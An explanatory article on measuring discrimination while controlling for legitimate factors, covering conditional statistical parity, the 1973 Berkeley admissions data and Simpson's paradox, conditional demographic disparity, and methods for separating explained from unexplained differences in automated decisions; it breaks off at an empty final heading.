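# Taking legitimate factors such as job role into account when measuring discrimination

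## Why comparing average incomes can mislead

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, schools and others to treat people worse because of characteristics such as sex or race. The simplest way to look for such treatment is to compare group averages, such as the average pay of men and women. But these averages can differ even when employers pay men and women equally for the same job, because one group may hold more of the higher-paid jobs. Conditional measures therefore compare only people who share a factor that counts as a legitimate reason for a difference, such as job role. However, if that factor is itself the result of discrimination, these measures will miss that discrimination.

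A made-up example shows both problems. Ten firms each employ one chief executive on $500,000 a year and 99 other people on $50,000. The firms employ 500 men and 500 women in total, and eight of the ten chief executives are men.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, at $500,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Other employees, at $50,000 | 492 | 498 |
| Average pay | $57,200 | $51,800 |
| Median pay | $50,000 | $50,000 |

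On average the women earn 9.4% less than the men, yet no woman earns less than a man in the same role. The gap arises because chief executives make up 1.6% of the men and 0.4% of the women. That difference of 1.2 percentage points, multiplied by the $450,000 between the two salaries, gives $5,400, which is the whole gap between the averages. The 9.4% is therefore not evidence of unequal pay for equal work. Comparing medians can instead hide a difference, since both would stay at $50,000 even if all ten chief executives were men.

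Suppose instead that five of the ten chief executives are women. Each sex then averages $54,500 and the gap disappears, although the pay for each job is unchanged. The difference within each role is zero in both cases, so it cannot show how people became chief executives. In the first case, boards may have turned women away, few women may have applied, or the imbalance may have been due to chance. If ten chief executives were drawn at random from these thousand people, the split would be at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

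*FairMod* (2018), a paper on removing discrimination from the predictions of statistical models, points out that an analyst who ignores profession and position may end up comparing the incomes of female chief executives with those of male kitchen hands. The ten firms do not come from that paper.

A raw comparison can also miss a disparity that is there. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, give a small data set in which 10 of 50 women and 15 of 75 men have high incomes, exactly 20% of each. Split the same people by employment sector and the balance disappears. In one sector 9 of 29 women have high incomes against 3 of 33 men, a lead for women of 22 percentage points. In the other it is 1 of 21 women against 12 of 42 men, and women trail by 24 points. Even a conditional measure can lose this pattern if it boils the sectors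 down to one number: weighted by size, as Liu and colleagues propose, the two differences average out at about one point. (Statisticians know the general phenomenon, in which a pattern changes or reverses once the data are split, as Simpson's paradox.)

### Definitions and formulas

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law forbids unequal treatment, such as sex, race, age or religion. The *outcome* is what the analyst compares between groups, such as pay, admission, a price or a model's decision. An *explanatory attribute* is a factor accepted in a given assessment as a legitimate reason for different outcomes. *FairTest* (2015), a paper on a software tool for finding disparities, defines it as a property on which "it is deemed acceptable to differentiate". A *stratum* consists of all the people who share one value of the explanatory attribute. In the ten firms, sex is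 the protected attribute, pay is the outcome, and job role is the explanatory attribute. There are two strata, one of 10 people and one of 990.

Write A for the protected attribute and Y for the outcome, with Y=1 for the good result. Raw parity between groups a and b, which the literature calls statistical or demographic parity, then means

P(Y=1 | A=a) = P(Y=1 | A=b)

The vertical bar reads "given", so the left side is the probability of a good outcome given membership of group a. Conditional statistical parity adds the explanatory attribute E on both sides:

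P(Y=1 | A=a, E=e) = P(Y=1 | A=b, E=e), for every value e

When the outcome measured is a salary above $100,000, the ten firms fail raw parity because 1.6% of men and 0.4% of women earn more than that amount. They satisfy conditional statistical parity because every chief executive, male or female, earns more than $100,000 and every other employee earns less.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, apply conditional statistical parity to bail decisions in the United States, where judges use computed risk scores to help decide which defendants to detain before trial. Under this requirement, a rule must detain equal proportions of each racial group after controlling for a limited set of "legitimate" risk factors. For example, black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions should be detained at equal rates.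 They compare this with "fairness through blindness", which forbids a rule to use race. They write that legitimate factors with no correlation at all with race are hard to find, and that ignoring race does not necessarily reduce racial disparities. In their view, conditional statistical parity mitigates both problems. However, if one group has more prior convictions on average, a rule can satisfy the requirement at every number of convictions and still detain a far larger share of that group.

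Suppose a court wants to prevent as much violent crime as it can for a fixed cost per detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that the best unconstrained rule detains everyone whose estimated risk exceeds a single threshold. If the rule must also satisfy conditional statistical parity, the best version generally needs thresholds that vary with both race and the legitimate factors. This is because estimated risk may be higher in one group even among people with the same number of convictions, and detention rates are then equal only if that group faces a higher threshold. Two defendants with the same record and the same estimated risk can then receive different decisions because of their race. Equal detention rates within a stratum can therefore conflict with applying a single threshold to everyone, which the researchers regard as an important form of equality in its own right.

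Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, state the requirement more generally. Their conditional parity requires the whole distribution of the outcome, not only the rate of good results, to be the same across groups at a given value of the conditioning variable. For salaries, men and women in the same position would need the same spread of pay as well as the same average. In their example, a woman at a consulting firm says it treats her worse than the men in her position. They note that by comparing herself with those men, she implicitly permits the firm to treat other positions differently. This concession is easy to overlook, and it matters a great deal if the firm also kept her out of a senior position, though not if her complaint is only about pay for the same work.

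In the same paper, Ritov and colleagues object to a raw comparison by the American Civil Liberties Union, which reported that a black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. They argue that the ratio alone cannot establish that police target black people, because rates of cannabis use might differ between the groups. This is a fair objection to the inference, but they give no figures on use, so the example doesn't show how much of the disparity would remain after controlling for use.

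Equality within roles or sectors does not guarantee equality overall, or vice versa. The ten firms have equal pay within roles but unequal averages, while the data set of Liu and colleagues has equal overall rates but unequal rates within sectors.

Australia's Workplace Gender Equality Agency reported in 2024 that female chief executives earned $159,000 less than male ones. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, *Are female CEOs underpaid?* (2024), objected that comparing chief executives' pay is like comparing apples and oranges. An analyst could respond by controlling for company size and industry too, but each added factor divides people into smaller strata. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) therefore prefers the conditional measure where one measurable attribute determines what people can claim, because it is feasible to compare people of equal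 income, or of equal height, but much harder to find enough who match on both. With only two women among the ten chief executives, one more split could leave a stratum with no women. Liu and colleagues give such a stratum a discrimination score of zero because no comparison is possible, so an all-male group of chief executives would get the same score as one with perfectly equal pay.

### Confounders, mediators and proxies

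Controlling for a factor such as job role can make discrimination easier to see or hide it, depending on how the factor relates to the protected attribute. In the diagram, an arrow means "affects" and a dashed line means "goes together with".

```
Confounder:   religion  <---  region    --->  pay
Mediator:     sex       --->  job role  --->  pay
Proxy:        race      - - -  zip code  --->  insurance premium
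```

A confounder is a common cause of the protected attribute and the outcome. If members of one religion are more likely to live in a low-wage region, a national comparison will show a pay gap between religions even if every employer ignores religion. Controlling for region corrects for this. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) calls such a disparity spurious, to distinguish it from one that the attribute causes directly or through other variables.

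A mediator is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Job role in the ten firms is a mediator if being a woman lowers a person's chance of becoming chief executive. Holding role fixed then leaves only the part of the effect of sex on pay that does not pass through role. This matters for research on sex and race because almost everything an analyst could control for comes later in life than either. A guide to discrimination law from the Stanford AI Lab calls the resulting error post-treatment bias, the distortion from estimating the effect of a characteristic fixed at conception while controlling for things that follow birth. Labour economists and lawyers call a control a tainted variable when the employer's own discrimination may have shaped it.

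A proxy carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. Ritov and colleagues give the example of American car insurers, who have charged higher premiums in mostly minority neighbourhoods, citing a higher risk of accidents there. In segregated areas, a zip code predicts a driver's race well. If an insurer sets premiums by zip code alone, drivers of every race within a zip code pay the same, so parity conditional on zip code holds automatically, whatever the reason premiums differ between zip codes. Ritov and colleagues call the requirement vacuous in such a case. By the same argument, any rule that ignores race satisfies parity conditional on all the inputs it uses, so a test that controls for every input can only detect whether the rule uses race itself.

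Even that test compares groups, so it can miss unequal treatment of individuals. In a hiring example from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), half of the men and half of the women with identical attributes are accepted, which satisfies conditional parity on every attribute other than sex. Yet in two matched pairs, the man and the woman get opposite decisions.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

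The law draws a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably on a protected ground than someone in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, gives property owners who refuse tenants from a racial minority as an example of direct discrimination. Her example of indirect discrimination is a club that accepts only a driving licence as identification, which shuts out visually impaired people. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. A claim of disparate treatment depends on comparing "similarly situated" people, and the Stanford AI Lab guide illustrates it with a company rule that any employee charged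 with theft loses their job. Dismissing a black employee charged with theft follows the rule, but it is disparate treatment if white employees on the same charge are only suspended. The charge works here much like an explanatory attribute. The employer may respond that the employees were not similarly situated, and the employee may reply that this explanation is a pretext. Disparate impact concerns neutral practices that fall more heavily on one group, and an employer can defend such a practice as job-related and necessary to the business.

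The doctrine of disparate impact is in dispute in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, violate the Constitution because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the law. The agency has since sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the test under civil rights law for any screening device, including software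 that scores résumés, is whether it measures what the job requires.

### Who decides which factors are legitimate

That question can't be answered by statistics alone, and it must be answered before anyone can calculate a conditional measure. Under Žliobaitė's definition of fairness, predictions may differ between groups only as far as non-protected characteristics justify, and Žliobaitė calls finding that level "non-trivial and very challenging". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) counts a factor as legitimate if ethics, the law or both can justify it. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) leaves the choice to legal or subject experts, and reports a proposal that courts make it case by case, in line with the European Court of Justice's approach.

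For monthly salaries, *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) accepts working hours as an explanatory attribute but rejects whether a person is a husband or a wife, although both correlate with sex. Even controlling for working hours is debatable, because if women work fewer hours because an employer gives the longer shifts to men, the control removes part of the discrimination from the measurement. Age is a stranger choice of explanatory attribute. *Fairness in AI* (2024) illustrates conditional statistical parity by separating young job applicants from the rest, although age is a protected ground in European employment law.

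The legal phrase "job-related" also leaves unclear which factors are legitimate. *Fair Enough?* (2023) suggests it could mean that a characteristic correlates with job performance. That seems too generous to employers, because if supervisors have rated women harshly for years, any characteristic more common among women will correlate with poor ratings and could therefore count as job-related.

Which factors to control for also depends on the complaint. A court hearing an equal-pay claim against one of the ten firms could reasonably compare people in the same role. If the complaint were that the firm does not promote women, the court could not accept role as the explanation, because role would be the outcome in dispute.

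## Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973

The best-known case of a raw disparity that disappeared once another factor was taken into account comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For the autumn of 1973, its graduate departments decided on 12,763 applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. They admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) asked whether this gap meant that the university discriminated against women. They use "bias" to mean any association between sex and admission that is too strong to be chance, and "discrimination" to mean decisions influenced by an applicant's sex when it has no bearing on qualifications.

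### From the campus total to the departments

The researchers deliberately began with a naive calculation. The departments admitted 41% of all applicants. If they had admitted men and women at the same rate, about 1,771 women would have got in, but only 1,494 did, a shortfall of 277 that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation assumes that men and women who apply in the same discipline are equally qualified, and that the mix of men and women applying to a field is unrelated to how hard the field is to enter.

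Departments at Berkeley choose their own graduate students, so the shortfall of 277 women should be traceable to particular departments. Sixteen of the 101 departments had no women applicants or rejected nobody, which left 85 to examine. Four of these had a shortfall of women so large that chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, but together they were only 26 women short. Another six had shortfalls of men that met the same threshold, 64 men in all.

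The gap in overall admission rates between men and women arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more of their applicants, men included. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. The correlation between the share of women among applicants and the difficulty of getting in was 0.56 across the 85 departments and 0.65 among the 17 largest.

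Bickel and colleagues illustrate the effect with two invented departments. Machismatics admits half of its applicants (200 of 400 men and 100 of 200 women). Social warfare admits a third (50 of 150 men and 150 of 450 women). Each department admits men and women at the same rate, yet the two together admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

To correct for this, the researchers worked out how many women each department would have admitted at its own overall rate, and added up the results:

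expected women = Σ wᵢ × (aᵢ / nᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the number of women who applied to department i, nᵢ the number of all its applicants, and aᵢ the number it admitted. The sum was 1,433. The departments admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than expected. By the Mantel-Haenszel test, a deviation that large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. For the four years before 1973, the same calculation gave differences of +24, −4, +25 and +7 women, all well within the range of chance. The researchers concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women applicants. They thought most of the departments that favoured women were trying to make up for long-standing shortages of women in their fields.

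### Simpson's paradox in the six largest departments

Teachers of statistics usually demonstrate Simpson's paradox, the change or reversal of a pattern once data are split, with a public extract from the Berkeley data. It covers the six largest departments under the letters A to F. R Graphics Cookbook's *Creating a Mosaic Plot* prints the counts in full:

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
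|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) |
| B | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| C | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) |
| D | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) |
| E | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) |
| F | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) |

Overall, the admission rate for men is 14 percentage points higher than for women. Within departments, women have the higher rate in four of the six, and men lead by three or four points in C and E. The pattern reverses because each group's overall rate is an average of its departmental rates, weighted by how many of its members applied to each department. Half of the men applied to A and B, which together admitted 64% of their applicants. Only 7% of the women applied to those two, and the rest applied to the other four departments, which together admitted 26%.

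In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from their statistics textbook, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) remove the effect by giving each department the same weight for men as for women. They multiply each department's admission rate for men by its total number of applicants, add the six products and divide by 4,526, the number of applicants to all six. They do the same for women. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women, and they conclude that any bias ran against the men.

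The size of this reversal depends heavily on the weights. If the men had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as the women and kept their own admission rates, 30.2% of them would have got in, against 30.4% of the women. If instead the women had applied in the men's proportions, 52% of them would have got in, against 45% of the men. The same table can thus give women a lead of a fraction of a point, four points or seven points. Nearly all of that lead comes from department A, which received 31% of the men's applications and 6% of the women's. Without department A, the averages calculated by the textbook's method are 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women.

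The formula of Bickel and colleagues shows the same pattern in these six departments, which together admitted 15 more women than expected. Department A had a surplus of 19, and the other five had a combined deficit of four. The table is therefore good evidence that the raw gap of 14 points arose because men and women applied to different departments, but much weaker evidence that Berkeley's departments in general preferred women.

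### Conditional demographic disparity

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, also uses the Berkeley figures, in a proposal for European courts. They observe that people rejected by software may never learn that others fared better, so victims and judges can no longer rely on hunches as they have in the past. European law also sets no fixed statistical test. They therefore propose conditional demographic disparity (CDD) as a minimum standard of statistical evidence for cases about automated decisions. CDD builds on a method for separating explained from unexplained differences that Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders first published in 2011.

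Their measure compares a protected group's share of the people who got the bad outcome with its share of those who got the good one. For women at Berkeley, the raw version is

demographic disparity = women's share of the rejected − women's share of the admitted

A positive result means women are over-represented among the rejected. The conditional version makes the same comparison within each stratum, here each department, and then averages the results, weighting each department by its number of applicants. Wachter and colleagues prefer to report the two averaged shares side by side, but subtracting one from the other gives a single number.

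| Department | Applicants | Women's share of the rejected | Women's share of the admitted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 5.7% | 14.8% | −9.1 |
| B | 585 | 3.7% | 4.6% | −0.9 |
| C | 918 | 65.6% | 62.7% | +2.9 |
| D | 792 | 46.7% | 48.7% | −2.0 |
| E | 584 | 68.4% | 63.9% | +4.5 |
| F | 714 | 47.5% | 52.2% | −4.7 |
| Weighted average | 4,526 | 39.4% | 41.4% | −1.9 |
| All six pooled | 4,526 | 46.1% | 31.7% | +14.4 |

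The raw disparity of 14 points against women becomes a conditional disparity of about two points in their favour. (The differences are calculated from the unrounded shares.)

These averages differ slightly from the published ones because Wachter and colleagues print 313 instead of the correct 353 as the number of men department B admitted. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, which describes the standard version of the data set, gives a total of 1,198 admitted men, which matches the sum of the six departments only if department B admitted 353. The textbook's rate of 63% for men in department B also matches 353. Someone probably copied the wrong cell, since 313 is the number of men department A rejected. Wachter and colleagues repeat the error in a later version of the article.

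The slip has little effect on the results. Using 353 instead of 313 changes the conditional averages from the 40% and 42% printed in the article to 39.4% and 41.4%. These are still two points apart, and the pooled shares still round to 46% and 32%.

The article also presents 46% and 32% as figures for the whole university, but they cover only the six departments, which received just over a third of the applications. According to the campus totals of Bickel and colleagues, women made up 38% of rejected applicants and 29% of those admitted, a raw disparity of nine points rather than fourteen.

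The article also attributes the differences between departments to chance, including the one in department A. This isn't plausible, because if department A had been equally likely to admit men and women, a lead for women as large as the one observed would occur about 17 times in a million. Bickel and colleagues report about 20 in a million for the department most biased against men, which is probably department A.

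### How CDD relates to admission rates

Within a single stratum, CDD is zero exactly when men and women have the same admission rate. Write w₁ and w₀ for the numbers of women admitted and rejected, and m₁ and m₀ for the men. Women's share of the rejected equals their share of the admitted when

w₀ / (w₀ + m₀) = w₁ / (w₁ + m₁)

Multiplying out gives w₀m₁ = w₁m₀, and rearranging this gives

w₁ / (w₁ + w₀) = m₁ / (m₁ + m₀)

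which says that the two admission rates are equal. A system with no disparity in any stratum therefore satisfies conditional statistical parity.

When the rates differ, however, the size of the disparity depends on how many women applied. In department B, women's admission rate was five points higher than men's, but their share of the admitted was less than one point higher than their share of the rejected, because only 25 of the 585 applicants were women. A court that looked only at the difference between the shares would tend to see small disparities wherever the protected group is small. Dividing the first share by the second, which gives about 1.2 in department B, reduces this problem.

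Averaging can also cancel out opposite disparities, as it did for the two employment sectors of Liu and colleagues. Bickel and colleagues had already pointed this out for their own measure. Suppose that machismatics admits 250 of its 400 men and 50 of its 200 women, while social warfare admits 200 of its 450 women and none of its 150 men. The first department admits 50 fewer women than expected and the second admits 50 more, so the total shows no bias. CDD is +33 points in the first department and −37.5 in the second, and since the departments are the same size, the average is about −2. This is nearly the same as the figure for the six real departments, even though one of the hypothetical departments rejects every man. An average over strata is therefore safe to interpret only alongside the results for each stratum.

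### The majority test in European cases

Wachter and colleagues contrast their measure with a test that they find implied in the wording of many judgments of the European Court of Justice, and which they name "negative dominance". Under this test, a rule looks discriminatory if the protected group makes up most of the people it disadvantages and only a minority of those it benefits:

share of the disadvantaged > 50% > share of the advantaged

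In practice, courts have usually wanted a much larger majority among the disadvantaged, such as 80% or 90%. The early cases concerned sex discrimination, where the test agrees with a comparison of rates because the two groups were about equal in size.

The test works badly for minorities because it finds discrimination only when a group makes up a majority of those harmed. The article imagines a company with 100 white and 10 black employees that makes a decision harming all 10 black employees. If the decision also harms 10 white employees, black employees are no longer a majority of those harmed, so the test finds no discrimination, even though the decision harmed every black employee and only one in ten white employees. A ban on beards raises the same problem. It affects practising Sikhs far more than other men, but Sikhs are only about 2% of British men with facial hair.

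Employers could also evade the test through what Wachter and colleagues call "divide and conquer". An employer who has disadvantaged mostly women could split them into black women, white women, Asian women and so on, until none of these groups is a majority of the disadvantaged.

Women made up only 34% of Berkeley's applicants, so the negative dominance test could barely detect discrimination against them. If the departments had filled the same number of places by admitting 13% of the women and 55% of the men, women would still have made up only half of those rejected. Wachter and colleagues report that Bickel later recalled the inquiry starting because the associate dean feared a lawsuit. Whatever the departments had done, the university would have had little to fear under negative dominance.

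The Court has described a better comparison, though it has not used it consistently. In *Seymour-Smith*, a case about a British rule requiring two years' employment, it recommended comparing the proportions of men who could and could not satisfy the rule with the same proportions among women. Wachter and colleagues call this the "gold standard" and present CDD as its statistical equivalent. The raw version of their measure matches the Court's comparison well, since it counts both winners and losers. But the Court's formula has no strata, and adding them changes what a claimant has to show.

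In a European Union discrimination claim, the claimant first establishes a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence of a disadvantage to require an answer, and the defendant may then try to justify the disadvantage. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) explains that a party claiming a justification must show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. If a court looked only at conditional figures in the first step, it would accept the defendant's explanation before the defendant had proved it. A woman suing Berkeley would then have no statistical case, and the university would not have to justify its admissions practices. Reporting the raw and conditional figures together, as Wachter and colleagues do for Berkeley, avoids this problem.

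Wachter and colleagues argue that the measure cannot show that a disparity is illegal or that it is justified. They say courts must decide which factors to condition on, whom the contested rule affects, and how large a disparity is too large, so that developers do not settle these questions by writing a threshold into their software. They prefer to judge a disparity by its size rather than its statistical significance, because a system that processes millions of people will produce significant differences too small to matter. The measure also needs data on sex, race or whatever attribute is at issue, and they acknowledge that asking companies to collect such data is not neutral.

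### Which strata, and how many

The definition of CDD, applied strictly, counts a disparity in any stratum against the system. Departments C and E would both fail, although chance alone would produce gaps as large as theirs, in either direction, at least about a third of the time.

Bickel and colleagues worked through this problem for their 85 departments. A test that wrongly accuses a fair department one time in twenty will accuse about four out of 85. The department with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance would produce 69 times in 100,000, which looks damning for a department picked in advance. But the researchers had searched 85 departments for the worst one. If p is the probability for one department, the probability of finding at least one result that extreme among 85 is

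1 − (1 − p)⁸⁵

For p = 0.00069, this is 5.7%. The researchers thought that was low enough to justify a closer look at the department, but not to prove that it had discriminated.

A disparity that remains after this correction may still have a cause that the data do not record. From 1969 to 1973, two of 94 departments admitted notably fewer women than expected, one by 16 women and the other by 40. The researchers thought the likely cause in one of them was a drive to recruit students from ethnic minorities, most of whom turned out to be men.

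For automated systems, Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group on its own only when convincing non-statistical evidence already points to bias against it. Otherwise they would combine the strata, as they do with the Berkeley departments. This reduces false alarms but allows the cancelling described above. The trade-off matters even more when software searches thousands of subgroups.

Choosing the factor that defines the strata is even harder. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* tests CDD on three data sets. Its researchers had no legal or subject experts to consult, and they say they chose the strata arbitrarily. They used prior convictions for predictions of reoffending, education for incomes, and grade averages for admission to law school. They also had to group numerical values into bands, such as no prior convictions, one to three, and more than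 three.

The researchers then trained models under a constraint that pushed the two groups' overall rates of favorable predictions closer together. They report both the raw and the conditional measure as ratios, with 1 meaning equality. For reoffending, with sex as the protected attribute, the constraint raised the raw ratio from 0.79 to 0.82 but lowered the conditional ratio from 0.83 to 0.58. For law school admissions, with race as the protected attribute, the raw ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.79 and the conditional ratio from 0.61 to 0.71. Reducing raw disparity can therefore increase conditional disparity, depending on the data and the strata.

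The paper also shows how easy the measure is to misread. It interprets the gap between the raw and conditional ratios as the part of the disparity that the explanatory attribute accounts for. For incomes and sex, before any correction, the raw ratio was 0.48 and the conditional ratio was 0.15. Taken at face value, men and women with the same education were further from equality than men and women overall, so education would be concealing part of the disparity rather than explaining it.

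Amazon includes CDD in SageMaker Clarify, its software for measuring bias in data sets and models. An engineer who uses CDD must name the factor that defines the strata. Wachter and colleagues want courts to make that choice.

### Was department a legitimate factor?

The argument for controlling for department is that admissions committees did not decide where people applied and could choose only among their own department's applicants. A fair test of whether committees treated women worse than men therefore compares men and women who applied to the same department. Bickel and colleagues warn that federal agencies relying on the campus totals would have felt justified in withholding large research grants from the university. Those grants also supported graduate students, so withholding them would have hurt women too.

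However, department is also a mediator if sex affects which department people apply to, and Bickel and colleagues thought that it did. They write that upbringing and schooling steer women into subjects with more competition for places, less funding and often worse job prospects. They point in particular to mathematics, for which schools had not prepared girls and boys equally. Departments that required more mathematics were on the whole easier to enter. One reason may be that people who lacked the mathematics for another field applied to the humanities and social sciences instead. Students in those subjects also took longer to finish, which left fewer places for newcomers each year. Controlling for department removes these effects from the measurement, including any caused by discrimination in schools.

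Conditioning on department also removes the effect of the university's own decisions. The university decides how many students each department may take, and that decision can disadvantage women even if every admissions committee treats applicants fairly. If the university halved the places in social warfare from 200 to 100 in the original version of the two-department example, the department would admit 25 of its 150 men and 75 of its 450 women, one in six of each. Across both departments, 41% of the men and 27% of the women would get in. The raw gap would double from 7 points to 14, but CDD would still be exactly zero. A woman who complained about the allocation of places would have a serious argument, and department could not be the explanatory attribute in her case, just as job role could not be in a complaint about promotion. Bickel and colleagues discuss why some fields had less room,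 but they do not test whether the university could have divided its places differently.

People may also choose a department because of how they expect it to treat them. If women avoided mechanical engineering because it had a reputation for turning women away, a comparison of admission rates would not count them, because they never applied. Women made up 2% of the department's applicants, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with unequal schooling.

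Controlling for department may also not be enough. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women applying to the same department were equally qualified, which they admit is false in its broadest sense. They considered checking this against test scores and undergraduate grades but saw enormous practical difficulties. The assumption matters most in department A, where women had a higher admission rate than men. The committee may have favoured women. But if only unusually well-prepared women applied to a department where men outnumbered them by almost eight to one, a committee that ignored sex would also have admitted women at a higher rate, and equal rates would have been a sign of discrimination against them. Later reanalyses by Freedman and colleagues and by Wachter and colleagues cannot settle the question because they rely on the public table, which records only each applicant's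 sex, department and result.

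## Income in US census data: separating explained from unexplained differences

Software that learns from past decisions can learn the discrimination in them. If a bank's loan officers turned down creditworthy women, a model trained on their decisions may do the same. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe the task as building a classifier (a model that sorts people into classes such as "accept" and "reject") that is as accurate as possible without repeating the discrimination. Early methods did this by making the classifier accept men and women at equal rates.

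Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, argue that equalizing rates can overcorrect, because a legitimate factor may account for part of the raw disparity. They split the disparity into an explained and an unexplained part and remove only the latter, which they call "bad" discrimination. The longer journal version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), calls it "illegal". A calculation cannot establish that a difference is bad or illegal, and Žliobaitė's 2015 survey uses the more neutral term "unexplained difference".

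In a chapter of *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*, Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013) illustrate overshooting with a hiring example. Eight men and eight women apply for a job, and the firm interviews the six with the most experience, four men and two women. To equalise the interview rates, the firm would have to interview three of each, and the third woman would have less experience than the man she replaced.

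### The bias model and its assumptions

The method starts from a simple model of how a biased decision comes about. A decision-maker scores each candidate's qualifications objectively, then adds a fixed amount b to a man's score or subtracts it from a woman's. Candidates get in if the adjusted score exceeds a threshold θ:

a man gets in if G(X) + b > θ

a woman gets in if G(X) − b > θ

Here X is everything known about the candidate other than sex, and G(X) is the objective score. The bias changes the decision only for people who score within b of the threshold, so an outstanding woman still gets in and a very weak man still doesn't. Žliobaitė and colleagues say this is consistent with experimental findings on discrimination. The model doesn't describe an employer who refuses all women, and Kamiran and Žliobaitė accept that it leaves some cases out.

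The researchers make three further assumptions:

- The law or an expert in the field nominates the protected and explanatory attributes.
- The explanatory attribute correlates with the protected attribute and also gives objective information about the outcome.
- Any discrimination in the historical data is direct, meaning that decision-makers treated women worse because they were women and not through some other factor such as postal code.

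Žliobaitė and colleagues check for correlations in the data using information gain, which measures how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about another. But information gain cannot show whether an attribute is legitimate. The researchers mention a lawsuit against a large consultancy that turned down applicants with criminal records, which were correlated with race. Hiring data could establish that correlation, but someone still had to judge whether a criminal record was relevant to the job.

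This is why the researchers let the law or experts decide which variables count as explanatory, and later work has kept this rule. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on which demographic mix AI-generated content should show, cites the 2013 journal version for the rule and adds that the mathematics of conditional parity cannot justify the choice of conditioning variables.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes criteria for choosing permitted variables in insurance. A permitted variable must reflect real differences in expected losses consistently across groups, and it must not act as a proxy for a protected attribute. However, a variable can explain a disparity only if the groups differ in it, in which case it carries some information about group membership. A literal ban on proxies would therefore leave nothing useful to control for, so insurers and regulators have to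 decide how much of this information is acceptable.

### Splitting the raw disparity

Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrate the split with a fictitious university that has two programmes.

| | Women who applied | Women accepted | Men who applied | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

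The raw disparity is 22 percentage points. Some of it arises because most women applied to medicine, which is harder to enter, and some because each programme accepted men at a higher rate than women. In symbols,

D_all = D_expl + D_bad

where D_all is the raw disparity, D_expl the explained part and D_bad the unexplained difference. The explained part is the disparity that would remain if each programme accepted men and women at the same rate:

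D_expl = Σ [P(e | m) − P(e | f)] × P\*(+ | e)

The sum runs over the strata, here the programmes. P(e | m) is the share of men who applied to programme e, P(e | f) is the share of women who did, and P\*(+ | e) is the reference rate, the rate at which the programme would have accepted everyone without bias. Nobody can observe that rate. Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate it as the plain average of the men's and the women's rates:

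P\*(+ | e) = [P(+ | e, m) + P(+ | e, f)] / 2

This gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. Then

D_expl = (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12 points

At these rates the university would have accepted 36% of the men and 24% of the women. The remaining 10 points are unexplained.

With this choice of reference rate, some algebra turns the unexplained difference into a weighted average of the gaps within strata:

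D_bad = Σ ½ [P(e | m) + P(e | f)] × [P(+ | e, m) − P(+ | e, f)]

Each stratum's weight is the average of two shares: the share of all men who are in it and the share of all women who are in it. Both programmes have a gap of 10 points, so the weighted average is 10. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, as they can in conditional demographic disparity. For Berkeley's six largest departments, the formula gives an unexplained difference of 3.6 points in favour of women.

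The assumption about direct discrimination matters because the formula would count the disparity as explained even if the university had caused it by steering women away from computer science.

### Which acceptance rate would have been fair?

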